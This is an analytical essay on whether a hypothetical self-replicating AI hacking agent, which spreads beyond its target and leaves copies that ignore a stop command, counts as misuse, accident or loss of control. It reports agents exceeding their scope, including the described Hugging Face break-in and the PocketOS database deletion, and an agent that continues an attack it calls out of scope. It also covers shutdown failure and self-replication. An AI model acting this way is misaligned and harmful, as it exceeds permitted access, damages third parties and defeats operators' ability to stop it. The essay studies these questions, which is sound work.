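# Is an escaped AI hacking agent a case of misuse, an accident or a loss of control?

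## The case to be classified and the three labels

An AI hacking agent combines a language model with software that lets the model break into computers with little or no human help. Security firms use such agents to test their clients' defences, and criminals use them in real attacks. Sometimes an agent ends up on machines that nobody meant it to attack. Writers may call such an event misuse, an accident or a loss of control. Each label suggests a different cause and remedy, so it helps to apply all three to one case.

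### The running example

An extortion group downloads an AI model, installs it on rented servers and connects it to attack software. The group names one company as the target and tells the agent to spread inside it. Three days later, copies of the agent are running on 40 machines. Fifteen of the machines belong to the target, and the other 25 belong to six firms the group never named. The group sends a stop command, but it reaches only 30 of the 40 copies. Each copy carries its own model, so the remaining ten can keep working even if the group switches off its rented servers.

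The group is the *operator*, the party that launches the agent and gives it its task. The *developer* is the organisation that trained the model. The *scope* is the set of machines the operator meant the agent to attack, in this case the target company's.

The case is invented, though much of it resembles recent crimes. *Ransomware gang talked AI agents into doing much of its dirty work* (Markovic, 2026) describes a gang that gave stolen passwords to AI agents and let them move through victims' networks towards full administrator rights. (Ransomware is software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays.) How much the humans do varies. *AI agent ran a full ransomware attack solo, Sysdig says* (Constantin, 2026) reports on JadePuffer, which the security firm Sysdig described as the first attack that an AI agent had planned and carried out from end to end. *3AM Hits European Schools*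 (Baciu) describes an attack in which a human at the keyboard handled some parts and an agent ran others.

Criminals also set limits for their agents. IntelFusions' *Rhysida affiliate ran ransomware attacks with an AI agent* (2026) summarises what the security firm CloudSEK found on a server that one attacker had left open to the internet. The attacker chose the targets, approved sensitive actions and kept written rules for the agent, one of which told it not to try out stolen passwords without permission. An extortion group could therefore plausibly have a scope in mind and care whether the agent keeps to it, if only because every extra victim is another chance of discovery. Most of what this attacker tried failed, though, and the successes came from leaked passwords and a single unpatched flaw, which is a reason not to overrate these operations.

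The best-known precedent for the spread into other people's systems occurred in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents escaped from a security test and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

### Agents, worms and where the model runs

An agent works in a loop. The software gives the model a goal and a description of the situation, the model replies with a next step, and the software carries out that step and reports the result. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) defines an AI agent by its ability to plan, adapt over several uncertain steps and act on its surroundings, all with little or no human oversight. This report uses a slightly looser definition, in which an agent takes many actions in a row without a person approving *each* one. The Rhysida attacker's tool therefore counts as an agent, although its owner could veto some actions.

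A *worm* is a program that copies itself from one computer to another without human help. A traditional worm repeats the attacks its author wrote into it, while an agent can examine each new machine and pick a different way in. The agent in the running example is also a worm, because it installs working copies of itself, including the model, on the machines it enters. This is called *self-replication*. An agent can attack many machines without self-replicating. If it broke into 40 machines from one rented server and left nothing on them that could act alone, switching off that server would end the attack.

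Much also depends on who holds the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, because anyone who has them can run the model. The developer of an *open-weight model* publishes the weights for download. The weights of a *hosted model* stay on the servers of the developer or another provider, and users send requests over the internet. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes the consequences of publishing weights. Removing the files from a download site hinders casual offenders, but nobody can recall the copies people already have. Users can retrain the model to stop refusing harmful requests, and its use is harder to monitor. Users also don't have to install any fixes the developer later issues.

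When an agent runs on a hosted model, the model's provider has records of its use and can cut off its access. *Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026) examines what the provider can see. In its set-up, the provider logs the model's text inputs and outputs, along with the time, the session and the customer's account. It can warn the customer, slow the account down or close it. The provider does not see what the agent does in the outside world, while the victim sees the attack but does not know which account is behind it. Even in the Hugging Face break-in, the connection to OpenAI emerged only when the two companies' separate investigations came together. Defenders may therefore take some time to find the account that needs to be closed.

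The distinction depends on where the model runs, and an open-weight model can be run by a provider or by its users. Some companies host open-weight models for paying customers and have logs and accounts for them, just as they would for a model with secret weights. The extortion group has avoided this by running the model itself on rented machines. The firm that rents them out can cut the power but keeps no log of the agent's instructions. If the group had used a hosted model, all 40 copies would have needed the provider for every step, and closing one account might have stopped them all, unless the agent had gained access to other accounts.

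### Four terms and the questions they answer

Misalignment belongs beside the three labels, because people often run it together with loss of control.

| Term | Meaning | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse | Harm that comes about because a person deliberately uses an AI system to cause harm | What did the operator want? |
| Accident | Harm that nobody intended, caused by a fault in design, instructions or containment | What went wrong? |
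| Loss of control | A state in which the people responsible can no longer reliably direct, change or shut down an AI system | What can still be done? |
| Misalignment | A model pursuing aims, or using means, that its developer or operator did not want | What was the model pursuing? |

Answering one question leaves most of the others open. If the gang's agent had stayed inside the target company and stopped on command, the case would be only misuse. A security tester who mistypes an address, hits a stranger's server and halts the agent a minute later has had an accident but kept control. An operator who loses the only key to the command channel has lost control, even if the agent is still carrying out its orders. An agent that ignores a rule may be misaligned without being out of control, provided its operator notices and can shut it down.

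The running example is harder to classify because several of the questions don't have simple answers. The group certainly meant to cause harm, but only to one company. People who call the case "misuse" and people who call it an "accident" first disagree about whether the group's intention covers the 25 machines elsewhere.

"Loss of control" is the most troublesome label because experts disagree on what it means. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025), from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, reviewed existing definitions and found no consensus firm enough for policymakers to use. The meaning in the table is close to the one in the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*, which refers to people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. Bengio and colleagues use a much stricter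 definition, under which the system must operate outside anyone's control and regaining control must be extremely costly or impossible. Ten copies that ignore a stop command seem to fit the Code's definition fairly well. Whether they meet the stricter one would depend largely on how easily the owners of those ten machines could find and wipe the copies.

*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) argues that control comes in degrees and that people can lose some of it to systems far below superintelligence. For example, a stop command might work on only three quarters of an agent's copies. Loss of control also need not be a surprise. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) allows that a system may resist oversight because somebody designed it to, and that control can fail even if the system doesn't seek power. A gang could build an agent to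 be hard to stop and then be unable to stop it themselves.

Bengio and colleagues note that misalignment can be defined relative to the intentions of developers, users or society at large. An agent that follows the extortion group's orders exactly does what its operator wants, and very likely what its developer forbids. A claim that the agent was misaligned is therefore unclear unless it specifies whose intentions the agent acted against. The spread to the six other firms is best judged against the operator's own instructions.

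### Two other operators

The first variant keeps every number the same, but the operator is now an authorised security tester. The target company has hired a firm to attack it and report the weaknesses, a practice called penetration testing, and the contract lists the machines that the tester may enter. Entering the 15 machines inside the company is now work that the client ordered, and the harm is confined to the 25 machines in firms that never agreed to a test. Nobody set out to hurt anyone, so misuse is hard to argue. But the ten copies that ignore the stop command are exactly as hard to stop as they were when criminals launched the agent.

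In the second variant, the operator is a state agency that wants secrets from one foreign company. Its officials mean to harm the target, as the gang did, but what they do may be legal in their own country, and police in the victims' countries may be unable to reach them. Chocron and colleagues cite a real campaign of this kind, in which a suspected Chinese state-sponsored group used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, against roughly thirty targets. That agent ran on a hosted model, so even a well-resourced operator may accept the risk that a provider is watching.

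### Three reasons for the spread

The bare facts of the example do not settle why the agent left the target company. Three explanations fit them equally well.

The instructions may have been vague. The group told the agent to spread inside the company, whose network has links to suppliers and sister firms, but didn't say where "inside" ended. The agent treated every connected machine as part of the job. A careful human accomplice might have asked where to stop, but the agent had no instruction to ask.

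The group may instead have drawn the boundary clearly but entered it wrongly in the settings. For example, one entry in the list of permitted addresses might cover a block that the target shares with other customers of the same data centre. The agent checks each address against the list and stays within it, as configured, but the list wrongly includes those customers' addresses.

In the third version, the instructions and the settings are both sound. The model's input includes a plain order to stay out of other firms' systems, but the agent enters one anyway, perhaps because a supplier's server offers the quickest route to the data it is looking for. This is the only version in which the model's behaviour departs from what the operator told it, so it is the only clear case of misalignment with the operator. The July incidents have drawn attention to this possibility. Axios' *Tenacious AI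 agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* states that "humans defined the objective while the agents improvised the means".

Under all three explanations, the six firms would see an intruder on the network and no sign of what anybody told it. The evidence that would distinguish the explanations is in the group's instructions, settings and logs, which an operator who runs an open-weight model shares with no one. CloudSEK could read the Rhysida attacker's rules only because the attacker had left the server exposed. Investigators of a real case like this might have to choose a label long before they knew which explanation was true.

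### What hangs on the label

The choice of label affects which defence gets money and attention, which authority responds and who pays. A government that sees misuse will tend to look at who can obtain capable models and how providers spot criminal customers. One that sees an accident will ask about testing and containment, and one that sees a loss of control will want ways to trace and shut down stray copies. Police routinely deal with extortion, whereas a faulty product might fall to a regulator. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) reserves the term "loss of control" for catastrophic or existential dangers, because these call for a different kind of response and more urgency, so under its definition ten stray copies would probably not trigger that response. Liability is the least settled part. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*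 that the White House would rather rely on lawsuits than on new rules to keep AI safe, but that experts doubt American law covers rogue agents. Chesterman (2026), in *They can book trips and manage work projects*, thinks that the law can handle many of the mistakes agents make and that the harder questions start where delegation turns into loss of control. Hugging Face could have tested some of these questions in court, but its head, Clément Delangue, said that it would not sue for now, although he thought there should be a way to hold companies accountable for mistakes that lead to cyberattacks, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *When Rogue AI Launches a Cyberattack, Who Is Legally Responsible?* (2026).

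## The view that it is misuse

People who call the running example misuse focus on the launch. The extortion group chose a company to harm and a tool that spreads by itself. Everything the agent did over the next three days happened because these criminals launched it. On this view, the six other firms are victims of the same crime as the target.

### The argument from intent and foreseeability

The definition of misuse does not require the operator to have intended the specific harm that resulted. The group used an agent to harm somebody, and doing so harmed six more firms. A stricter reader could count only the harm the operator wanted, so defenders of the misuse label need a reason to prefer the broader reading. The best one is that the group could foresee the wider spread.

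The group chose an agent whose copies each carry their own model, and told it to spread. The group also knew that company networks connect to suppliers, customers and shared data centres. It could have required a human to approve each new machine, much as the Rhysida attacker did for sensitive actions. By skipping such precautions, the group accepted a fair chance of extra victims, even if it did not want them.

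People tend to judge someone in this position harshly. Someone who sets fire to a shop to ruin its owner gets little sympathy for not having meant to burn down the flats above it. Courts often reason in a similar way. A person who shoots at one man and kills another is usually guilty of murder, because the law transfers the intent from the intended victim to the actual one. In many American states, a robber can be guilty of murder if somebody dies during the robbery, even if nobody meant to kill. An American appeals court upheld the conviction of Robert Morris, whose 1988 worm spread much further than he wanted, because prosecutors had to prove only that he meant to enter the computers.

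The rule about robbers has many critics, and England abolished its version in 1957. But the argument for misuse depends only on a milder idea, that a person who starts a serious wrong takes on some of the risk of how it turns out. The comparison with the misdirected shot is fairly close, since the group wanted to break into computers and the unwanted harm was more break-ins.

Incentives also support this view. If an agent's unwanted spread counted as something milder than misuse, an operator could reduce its blame by choosing a tool it controls badly. A careless gang could call most of its break-ins accidents and would then be held responsible for fewer of them than a careful gang.

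### Benign and malicious operators

Chocron and colleagues build the operator's intent into their taxonomy of the harm that agents cause. They call an operator benign if it does not seek the harmful outcome, however severe the harm and whoever ends up responsible for it. They sort a benign operator's failures by where the fault lay:

- in the agent, for example when it misinterprets its goal;
- in the operator's own work, such as faulty settings or too broad a mandate;
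- in the surroundings, as when a web page contains planted instructions that redirect the agent.

They instead sort a malicious operator's attacks by target: computer systems, individuals, groups of people, shared resources such as open platforms, and other AI systems.

The extortion group is malicious, and its attack belongs under computer systems, where the taxonomy lists intrusion and "lateral movement" (moving between machines inside a network). That category covers the 15 machines at the target company. It doesn't cover the other 25, at six other firms, because Chocron and colleagues describe intentional harm as the purpose of the deployment, and the group had no purpose involving those firms. The taxonomy does include "out-of-scope actions", but only among the mistakes of benign operators, so it has no category for a criminal whose agent goes further than the criminal wanted.

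The reason lies in what the taxonomy is for. Chocron and colleagues want to trace an agent to the customer account behind it. Investigators plant distinctive content where the agent will read it, and the model's provider then searches its logs for that content. A benign operator won't try to filter the markers out, but a criminal might, so the investigators need sturdier ones. For this purpose the group is malicious towards all 40 machines, because it would hide from the six firms as eagerly as from the target. The launch really does settle the question that Chocron and colleagues needed to answer. (Their method would not find this particular group, which runs the model itself.)

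### The objection to "rogue"

The misuse view also draws support from criticism of the phrase "gone rogue". Many headlines used it to describe AI agents after the Hugging Face break-in, and a number of lawyers, researchers and journalists objected that it moves blame from people to software.

The most powerful person who holds this view is Andrew Ferguson, chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, the country's consumer protection agency. Zweifel-Keegan reports in *The FTC says your company's agents are your problem* that Ferguson regards human-like descriptions of agents as an attempt to shield companies from liability. Ferguson argued that when someone tells a tool to do something and the tool does it, nobody asks what to do about the tool. According to Brinsa (2026), in *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi*, he also said that when companies had claimed a system slipped out of human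 control, audit trails later showed it had done what it was told. Brinsa adds that no rule, statute or court decision yet supports Ferguson's position.

In the AI Now Institute's *What really happened when OpenAI bots escaped a cybersecurity test*, Heidy Khlaaf, a former safety engineer at OpenAI, calls the rogue story "a convenient framing" that credits the models with an autonomy or intent they don't have. She says it absolves OpenAI of responsibility and makes its products look unstoppable. *‘Going rogue’* (Ahmed, 2026) quotes the neuroscientist Anil Seth, who said that Anthropic's agents were doing exactly what people had told them to do. It also uses the phrase "accountability laundering" from the AI researcher Kate Crawford, who describes a shell game in which the designer, the company that deploys the system, the client and the user can all say that nobody knows yet who is responsible.

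In Cybernetic Forests' *Models Don't Go Rogue*, Eryk Salvaggio calls the models "less 'rogue,' more 'off leash'", because OpenAI had removed their safeguards, set them some tasks that no model had ever solved and left them a route to the internet. The Associated Press has warned journalists that AI systems do not think, feel, want or understand, according to the Columbia Journalism Review's *AI Can’t Really ‘Go Rogue’*.

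Most of these critics were talking about companies that test their own models, and none of those companies set out to harm Hugging Face or anyone else. The critics mostly allege carelessness. Khlaaf complains that OpenAI neglected basic engineering, which would make the break-in an accident for which somebody is to blame. So the criticism shows that people are responsible, which is a weaker claim than misuse. The criticism applies more strongly to the extortion group, whose original order was already a crime. Furze (2026), in *Rogue AI*, mentions a case that may be closer to misuse, in which a government in the Asia-Pacific region lost 2,500 personnel records to a swarm of open-source agents. Furze denies that this was rogue AI either.

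Other writers defend the word "rogue". The Foundation for American Innovation's *On the Loose* (2026) says OpenAI's agents went rogue because they got into Hugging Face "without the knowledge or approval of any human". In *Going rogue*, Haggstrom worries about people so convinced that agents cannot act outside their users' intentions that they dismiss the evidence as lies. Scientific American's *The real danger in OpenAI’s Hugging Face hack* reports that Marius Hobbhahn, who heads Apollo Research, accepts "rogue" if it means behaviour far from what OpenAI intended, but not if it means a model with malicious goals of its own. Much of the disagreement disappears once these two meanings are separated. An agent can do something nobody wanted without malice, and the people who launched it can still be to blame.

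### The authorised tester

The misuse label fits the authorised tester badly. Like a criminal, the tester chose a tool that spreads and knows that company networks lead into other networks. If foreseeable spread were enough for misuse, the tester would be guilty of it too, and few people would accept that. The label therefore has to depend mainly on the operator's intent. Foreseeability can then extend the label to victims the operator did not choose.

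Defenders of the view can accept this. They can say that their claim was always about operators who mean harm, and that a tester who means none belongs in another category. The rule about robbers likewise covers an unwanted death only if there was a robbery. The taxonomy also fits the tester's case quite well, because when the operator is benign, the agent's entry into the 25 outside machines counts as an out-of-scope action.

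The tester may still deserve blame. A security adviser at KnowBe4 Africa argues in TechRadar's *When AI agents go rogue, the law doesn’t disappear* that investigators should ask whether the organisation could have foreseen the overreach and took reasonable steps against it. A tester who could have foreseen it but did not take such steps is negligent.

A drawback of this reply is that nobody can label the incident until they find out who launched the agent and why, even though the six firms need the same help in both cases.

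### The 25 machines the group did not want

A harder objection is that the group intended the agent to hack 15 machines and had no intention either way about the others. Defenders of the misuse view can reply that the group foresaw the spread, or should have. The strength of that reply depends on why the agent left the target company.

The case for misuse is strongest if the instructions were vague. A group that orders an agent to spread without saying where to stop is at least reckless. If the group set a boundary but entered it wrongly in the settings, it took some care and then made a clerical mistake. The KnowBe4 adviser warns that "misconfiguration" can be evidence of negligence. But negligence falls well short of intent, and almost the only reason to call this case misuse is that the group was already committing a crime.

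If the agent disobeyed a clear order, whether the case is misuse depends on what operators could have known about such models at the time. A gang might have been surprised in 2024, but it would have a much weaker excuse after the incidents of summer 2026. Legal experts in the Independent Tribune's *When AI goes rogue* make a similar point about civil lawsuits, saying that more frequent break-ins by autonomous agents could make the next one easier to call foreseeable.

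Foreseeability must have a limit, or every later harm would count as foreseeable. Research published by LawAI, an institute for law and AI, argues that foreseeability should continue to limit liability for autonomous agents, and that courts should examine the facts of each case before deciding what caused the harm. If one of the ten stray copies breaks into a hospital a year after police have arrested the whole group, the launch is still one of the causes. But by then the copy has found its own way through many networks, and other people have had a year to find it. The misuse label seems right for the 25 machines in the first three days, at least where the instructions were vague, but much less fitting for the hospital.

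### An agent that broke a stated limit

A traditional worm has no orders it could disobey, but an agent that entered the six firms against a plain instruction would have disobeyed its operator. The term "misuse" covers both cases without distinguishing them.

Defenders of this view can answer that the difference doesn't affect guilt. The Harvard Gazette's *Is that bot a Pomeranian or a wolf* (2026) reports a proposal by Jordi Weinstock, a lecturer at Harvard Law School, to use the law on dogs as a framework for deciding who is responsible for a harmful agent. Defenders could use the same comparison to argue that a man who sets his dog on one neighbour is still to blame if it disobeys him and bites another.

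Brinsa offers a more careful version, based on an incident in April 2026 at PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental firms. A coding agent had a problem with its login details, found an access token in an unrelated file and used it to delete the company's live database and the backups. The agent broke explicit safety rules that PocketOS had given it, but it didn't exceed its access, because the token allowed the deletion and the platform didn't require confirmation. Brinsa concludes that how much damage an agent can do usually depends on its access, which people supply.

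That works less well for a hacking agent. PocketOS had left the token within reach, whereas the extortion group had no access to the six firms to give its agent, which found a way in itself. Salvaggio's argument fits better. He says anyone who optimises a model to find exploits, which are ways to break in using software flaws, should expect it to find them. The group did not train the model, but it chose one for this ability.

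So the reply holds up about blame, but it is much less useful for preventing the next case. Alan Woodward, a visiting professor of cybersecurity, told Scientific American that OpenAI's agent "was asked to do something, and it did it". Hobbhahn disagreed, arguing that hacking another company was clearly not an acceptable way to complete the task. Salvaggio quotes a line of agent text from the independent evaluator METR that supports Hobbhahn. In it, the agent acknowledges that the attack "is outside intended scope" and then recommends continuing. This line and the PocketOS case are evidence against any general claim that agents in such incidents only do as they are told.

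If the extortion group's agent obeyed its orders, arresting the group removes most of the problem, apart from the stray copies. If the model overrode a clear limit, it might do the same for an authorised tester, so its developer would need to know. Someone who calls the case misuse can also say that the model was misaligned with its operator.

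## The view that it is an accident, and the worms that outran their makers

People who call the running example an accident point to the 25 machines that the extortion group never meant to attack. Those break-ins happened because of a fault in the design, the instructions or the containment, and the same fault could have caused the same damage under an operator with better motives.

### The same fault under a different operator

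The strongest argument for this view comes from the case of the authorised tester. If the tester, rather than the criminals, ran the agent and everything else stayed the same, the agent would still leave the target company by the same route, enter the same six firms and leave behind the same ten copies that ignore the stop command. The operator's motive therefore does not explain the spread. Repairing the faulty boundary would protect the six firms from either operator.

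Motive may still matter before launch. A tester has a contract that lists the permitted machines and a client who will be angry about a mistake, so a tester is more likely to check the boundary first. The argument is also limited to the 25 outside machines, because the group intended the harm to the other 15.

Supporters of the accident view can also point out that self-spreading programs have surprised their makers since 1988, though how surprised the makers were, and how much they cared, varies considerably from case to case.

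### The Morris worm

On 2 November 1988 Robert Morris, a first-year graduate student at Cornell University, released a worm onto the internet, which then connected about 60,000 computers. According to *United States v. Morris* (1991), the Second Circuit ruling that upheld his conviction, he wanted to show how poor network security was. He designed the worm to spread widely but use little computing time, so it would not attract attention.

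Each copy of the worm checked whether a machine was already infected before installing itself, because several copies on one machine would have slowed it down and made the worm easier to notice. Morris worried that administrators would program their machines to answer "yes" falsely, so he had the worm install itself anyway after every seventh "yes". He badly underestimated how often copies would reach infected machines. Copies piled up, and many machines crashed or froze.

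*The Internet Worm Incident* (Spafford, 1991) describes the rule a little differently, based on a reading of the code. On this account, one copy in seven became "immortal" because it never looked for other copies, and this was probably the main cause of the overload. Another fault was that a copy due to quit kept guessing passwords for a while first. *With Microscope and Tweezers* (Eichin and Rochlis, 1989) found timing errors that made the check likely to fail when several copies arrived together or the machine was already busy. Extra copies were therefore less likely to quit on an overloaded machine, which overloaded it further.

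Nobody knows how many machines the worm infected. *Virus Highlights Need for Improved Internet Management* (1989), by the US Congress's audit office, GAO, traces the familiar figure of 6,000 to an estimate that the worm had infected a tenth of the machines at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). Somebody then applied that rate to the whole internet. A Harvard researcher who questioned users thought 1,000 to 3,000 was more accurate, and estimated the cost at $100,000 to $10 million.

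Spafford points out that the worm had no mechanism to halt its spread. When Morris saw how fast it was multiplying, he contacted a friend at Harvard, who at 3:34 the next morning posted anonymous instructions for stopping it. The message took more than a day to get through. Eichin and Rochlis found that it had sat for about 20 hours at a mail relay, which was probably offline for most of the crisis. Many sites had also shut off their mail to keep the worm out, which prevented them from receiving advice on how to remove it.

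Morris's intentions were less clear at the time than the later court ruling suggests. Spafford, writing before any verdict, thought the motive was unknown and criticised people who guessed it from the program's behaviour. The code contained no commands to destroy data, but Spafford thought it unlikely that Morris had started the worm by mistake or meant it to stay small. Meredith (1989), in *Cornell Panel Concludes Morris Responsible For Computer Worm*, reports that Cornell's inquiry accused him of "reckless disregard" for the probable consequences. A fuller copy of the article, posted by comer (1989) as *a nice summary of the Cornell report*, adds that the inquiry found no evidence that he wanted the worm to replicate uncontrollably, though he probably wanted it to spread widely.

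Morris's worm spread widely, as he wanted, but more copies ran on each machine than he intended. The overload is a good example of an accident, but the break-ins were deliberate. Morris had no list of permitted targets, so his worm could not exceed its scope as the extortion group's agent did.

### Stuxnet

Stuxnet, which security researchers discovered in 2010, was a worm built to sabotage industrial equipment at Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz. The computers there had no internet connection, so the worm had to spread to them on its own, for example on a USB stick.

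The makers did build in some limits. Symantec's *Stuxnet Dossier* (2011) found that a copy on a USB stick deleted itself after its third infection, and that the worm's methods of spreading worked only within local networks. Later versions were set to stop infecting machines after a date in June 2012. The sabotage code acted only on a specific arrangement of industrial controllers, so an ordinary office computer could carry the worm without much harm.

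Even so, by late September 2010 Symantec had counted about 100,000 infected machines, roughly 60% of them in Iran and the rest across more than 150 countries. Each copy of the worm kept a record of the machines it had passed through, so Symantec could trace 12,000 infections back to five organisations with a presence in Iran. Symantec concluded that the worm had escaped from these organisations through their work with partners. Virus Bulletin's *Stuxnet infected Natanz plant via carefully selected targets* (2014) attributes the spread from one of the five, Behpajooh Co, to errors and design flaws. This contradicts a popular story that the worm escaped from Natanz. The wider spread also led to Stuxnet's discovery, which its makers presumably did not want.

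It is unclear whether the spread was a mistake. Symantec describes the extra infections as probably unintentional, but also suggests that the attackers may have accepted them in order to reach the target. If the attackers foresaw the infections and accepted them, "accident" is the wrong word. The limits built into the worm show that its makers wanted some containment, but they don't show how much spread the makers would tolerate.

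Even the intended damage is hard to measure. In *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1,000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?* (2010), Albright, Brannan and Walrond report that Iran replaced about 1,000 centrifuges in late 2009 or early 2010, more than normal breakage would explain, and that Stuxnet could have been the cause. Langner's *To Kill a Centrifuge* (2017) calls the outcome unclear because nobody has published how many controllers the worm infected.

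Stuxnet's makers were better at limiting where it could do damage than where it could spread. The extortion group's agent has no comparable limit on its damage, since it can steal or lock files on any machine it enters.

### WannaCry and NotPetya

WannaCry, a worm that locked victims' files and demanded payment in bitcoin, appeared on 12 May 2017. Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) say in *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* that it encrypted hundreds of thousands of systems within days and disrupted Britain's National Health Service. The worm tried internet addresses at random, so its makers can hardly have meant to limit its spread, and its wide reach is poor evidence for the accident view.

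Before locking any files, each copy of WannaCry tried to contact a web address that nobody had registered, and shut down if it got an answer. Marcus Hutchins, a British security researcher, registered the address within hours so that he could track the infections. He learned only afterwards that this had triggered a kill switch. Machines that WannaCry had already locked stayed locked, and copies that couldn't reach the address carried on.

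Nobody outside the group that made WannaCry knows why the worm included this check. Two common explanations are that its makers wanted an off switch, or that the check was a clumsy way to detect researchers' test systems, which often answer any web request. Some researchers have suspected that the worm got out before it was finished, partly on the evidence that its makers had no reliable way to match payments to victims. If so, the release was an accident, even if the eventual spread was not.

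NotPetya followed on 27 June 2017. The attackers, whom Western governments identified as Russian military intelligence, hid it in an update to M.E.Doc, a Ukrainian accounting program. Once inside a company, NotPetya spread automatically through the internal network. Many international firms had offices in Ukraine connected to their worldwide networks, so within hours the worm had hit the Danish shipping company Maersk and the American drug maker Merck. Maersk put its loss at up to $300 million. Guan and colleagues put the worldwide damage at more than $10 billion, a figure from the journalist Andy Greenberg, who attributed it to a White House assessment. The figure is an estimate, partly because much of the damage was lost business, which is hard to count.

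NotPetya looked like ransomware, but paying the ransom could not restore the files, and most analysts think its makers wanted destruction. The attackers spread it through a Ukrainian accounting program, which suggests that the intended victims were in Ukraine. They may have misjudged how far the worm would spread through company networks. Or they may have known it would reach other countries and not cared, or been happy to punish foreign firms for doing business in Ukraine.

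NotPetya is the closest of the older cases to the running example, particularly if the group's instructions were vague. Both attackers chose a target and released something that would spread inside it, and both targets turned out to have connections to other places. But NotPetya's makers left no reliable evidence that they wanted the worm to stay within a boundary, so it is easier to show that the foreign damage was foreseeable than that it was an accident.

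### How safety engineers explain accidents

The MIT engineer Nancy Leveson developed STAMP (System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), which treats safety as keeping a system within set limits. People, organisations and machines do this by sending commands and receiving feedback. Investigators once looked mainly for the part that broke, but in STAMP an accident can follow when a command or feedback link is missing, slow or wrong, even if every part works as designed.

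STPA, or System-Theoretic Process Analysis, is the method for finding such dangers before they cause harm. Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025), in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, apply it to systems that contain AI. The analysis has four steps:

1. Name the losses to prevent, and the states of the system (called hazards) that could lead to them.
2. Draw the control links, with the commands going one way and the feedback going the other.
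3. Ask how each command could be unsafe. Somebody might fail to give it when it is needed, give it when it isn't, give it at the wrong time or keep it up for the wrong length of time.
4. Work out why that might happen.

The Morris worm shows why the approach is useful. The one-in-seven rule worked as Morris wrote it, but it became dangerous when combined with the real rate of reinfection, which he had misjudged. There was no command to halt the copies, and the warning that might have served instead had to travel over the network that the worm had clogged.

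For the running example, the loss to prevent is harm to the six outside firms, and the hazard is an agent acting on machines beyond the target company. The main control links are these:

| Link | What it should do | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Group to agent | State the target and where it ends | Depends on the explanation |
| Scope check between agent and network | Block any machine outside the target | **Failed: the agent entered 25 outside machines** |
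| Agent to group | Report each new machine promptly | Did not lead to a stop command for three days |
| Group to copies | Stop every copy | Reached 30 of 40 |
| Hosting firm to rented servers | Cut the power | Available, but useless for copies elsewhere |
| Developer to model | Watch its use and cut it off | Missing, because the group runs the model itself |

The scope check failed first under all three explanations. If the instructions were vague, nobody had defined where the target ended. If the settings were wrong, the check worked but used a list that included other firms. If the agent disobeyed a clear order, the only check was the model's own compliance. A correct list of permitted targets, enforced by software the agent could not change, would have protected the six firms in each case.

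The stop command's failure is a separate problem. It explains why ten copies are still running but not why any copy entered the six firms. A working stop command would have limited the damage but might not have prevented the first outside break-in.

The method's first step requires someone to decide which losses matter, and an extortion group would decide differently from its victims. Barrett and colleagues avoid this difficulty by leaving malicious people out of their analysis. They also say that control has been lost whenever a controlled system goes outside its safety limits. In that sense almost every accident is a loss of control, even one where a tester mistypes an address and halts the agent a minute later.

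### Fixed code and chosen means

The most obvious objection to the precedents is that the four worms ran fixed code. Morris could in principle have worked out what his program would do by studying it and the network. An agent picks its next step as it goes, and Guan and colleagues stress that an AI-driven worm can devise new attacks for each machine. If such an agent enters a supplier's server against orders, it seems odd to class this with a miscalculated reinfection rate.

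Engineers can reply that they often work with unpredictable parts, including people. STPA was designed for systems with humans in them, and Barrett and colleagues give this as a reason to try it on AI. A bank limits what a cashier can do alone so that it doesn't have to rely on each cashier's honesty. Similarly, someone who launches an unpredictable agent and relies only on its obedience has made a design mistake. Both the agent's choice and the missing barrier help explain the escape.

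This is a good reply if the instructions were vague or the settings were wrong, because the agent then did nothing its operator had ruled out. It is weaker if the agent disobeyed, because a hacking agent is good at getting past barriers such as the scope check. Barrett and colleagues describe a related danger, an AI system that obeys a kill switch only when doing so doesn't interfere with its own goals. A designer would then need a barrier that holds against the agent's own efforts, which Morris never needed for his worm. Barrett and colleagues also say their framework does not try to solve alignment, the problem of giving a model the right aims. "Accident" can still describe the disobedient agent, since a model that ignores clear limits has a fault, but the label gives little idea of how hard that fault may be to repair.

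### The charge that "accident" excuses recklessness

The other serious objection is moral. In everyday speech, calling something an accident suggests that nobody is much to blame, which is why many road-safety campaigners prefer the word "crash". Calling 25 of an extortion group's 40 break-ins accidents could therefore make the group seem less responsible for them. Spafford raised the same concern in the Morris case, warning that excusing computer vandals because they claim to have meant no damage would do little to deter them and might encourage others.

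Calling the escape an accident, as defined here, does not excuse anyone, because people can be badly at fault for harm they did not intend. Cornell's inquiry found no evidence that Morris wanted his worm to replicate uncontrollably, but still called him reckless. Defenders of the accident view can likewise say that the group did not intend the agent to spread, but that launching a self-replicating agent without a reliable boundary was inexcusable.

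I find no contradiction in that answer, but it leaves a practical problem.

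## The view that it is loss of control

People who call the running example a loss of control think the label should describe the situation responders face, whatever brought it about. They point out that ten copies of the agent are still operating, and that deciding how much to blame the extortion group will not stop them.

### The argument from the state of affairs

Fire crews treat a wildfire as out of control whether an arsonist or lightning started it, because they have the same work to do. Similarly, whoever launched the agent, somebody has to find the ten copies, check whether they are still spreading and wipe the machines. Aviation already uses "loss of control" in much this way. Apollo Research's *Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) found that the term can refer to a remote pilot being unable to command a drone.

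Stopping 30 of the 40 copies also helps less than it might seem. Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026) point out in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* that defenders can't contain a self-spreading agent at a single point, because they have to disable every copy. If the agent in the running example grew exponentially from one copy to 40 in three days, it doubled about every 13 and a half hours. At that rate, the ten remaining copies would become 40 again in a little over a day. In practice, growth would probably slow because few machines have the hardware to run a capable model.

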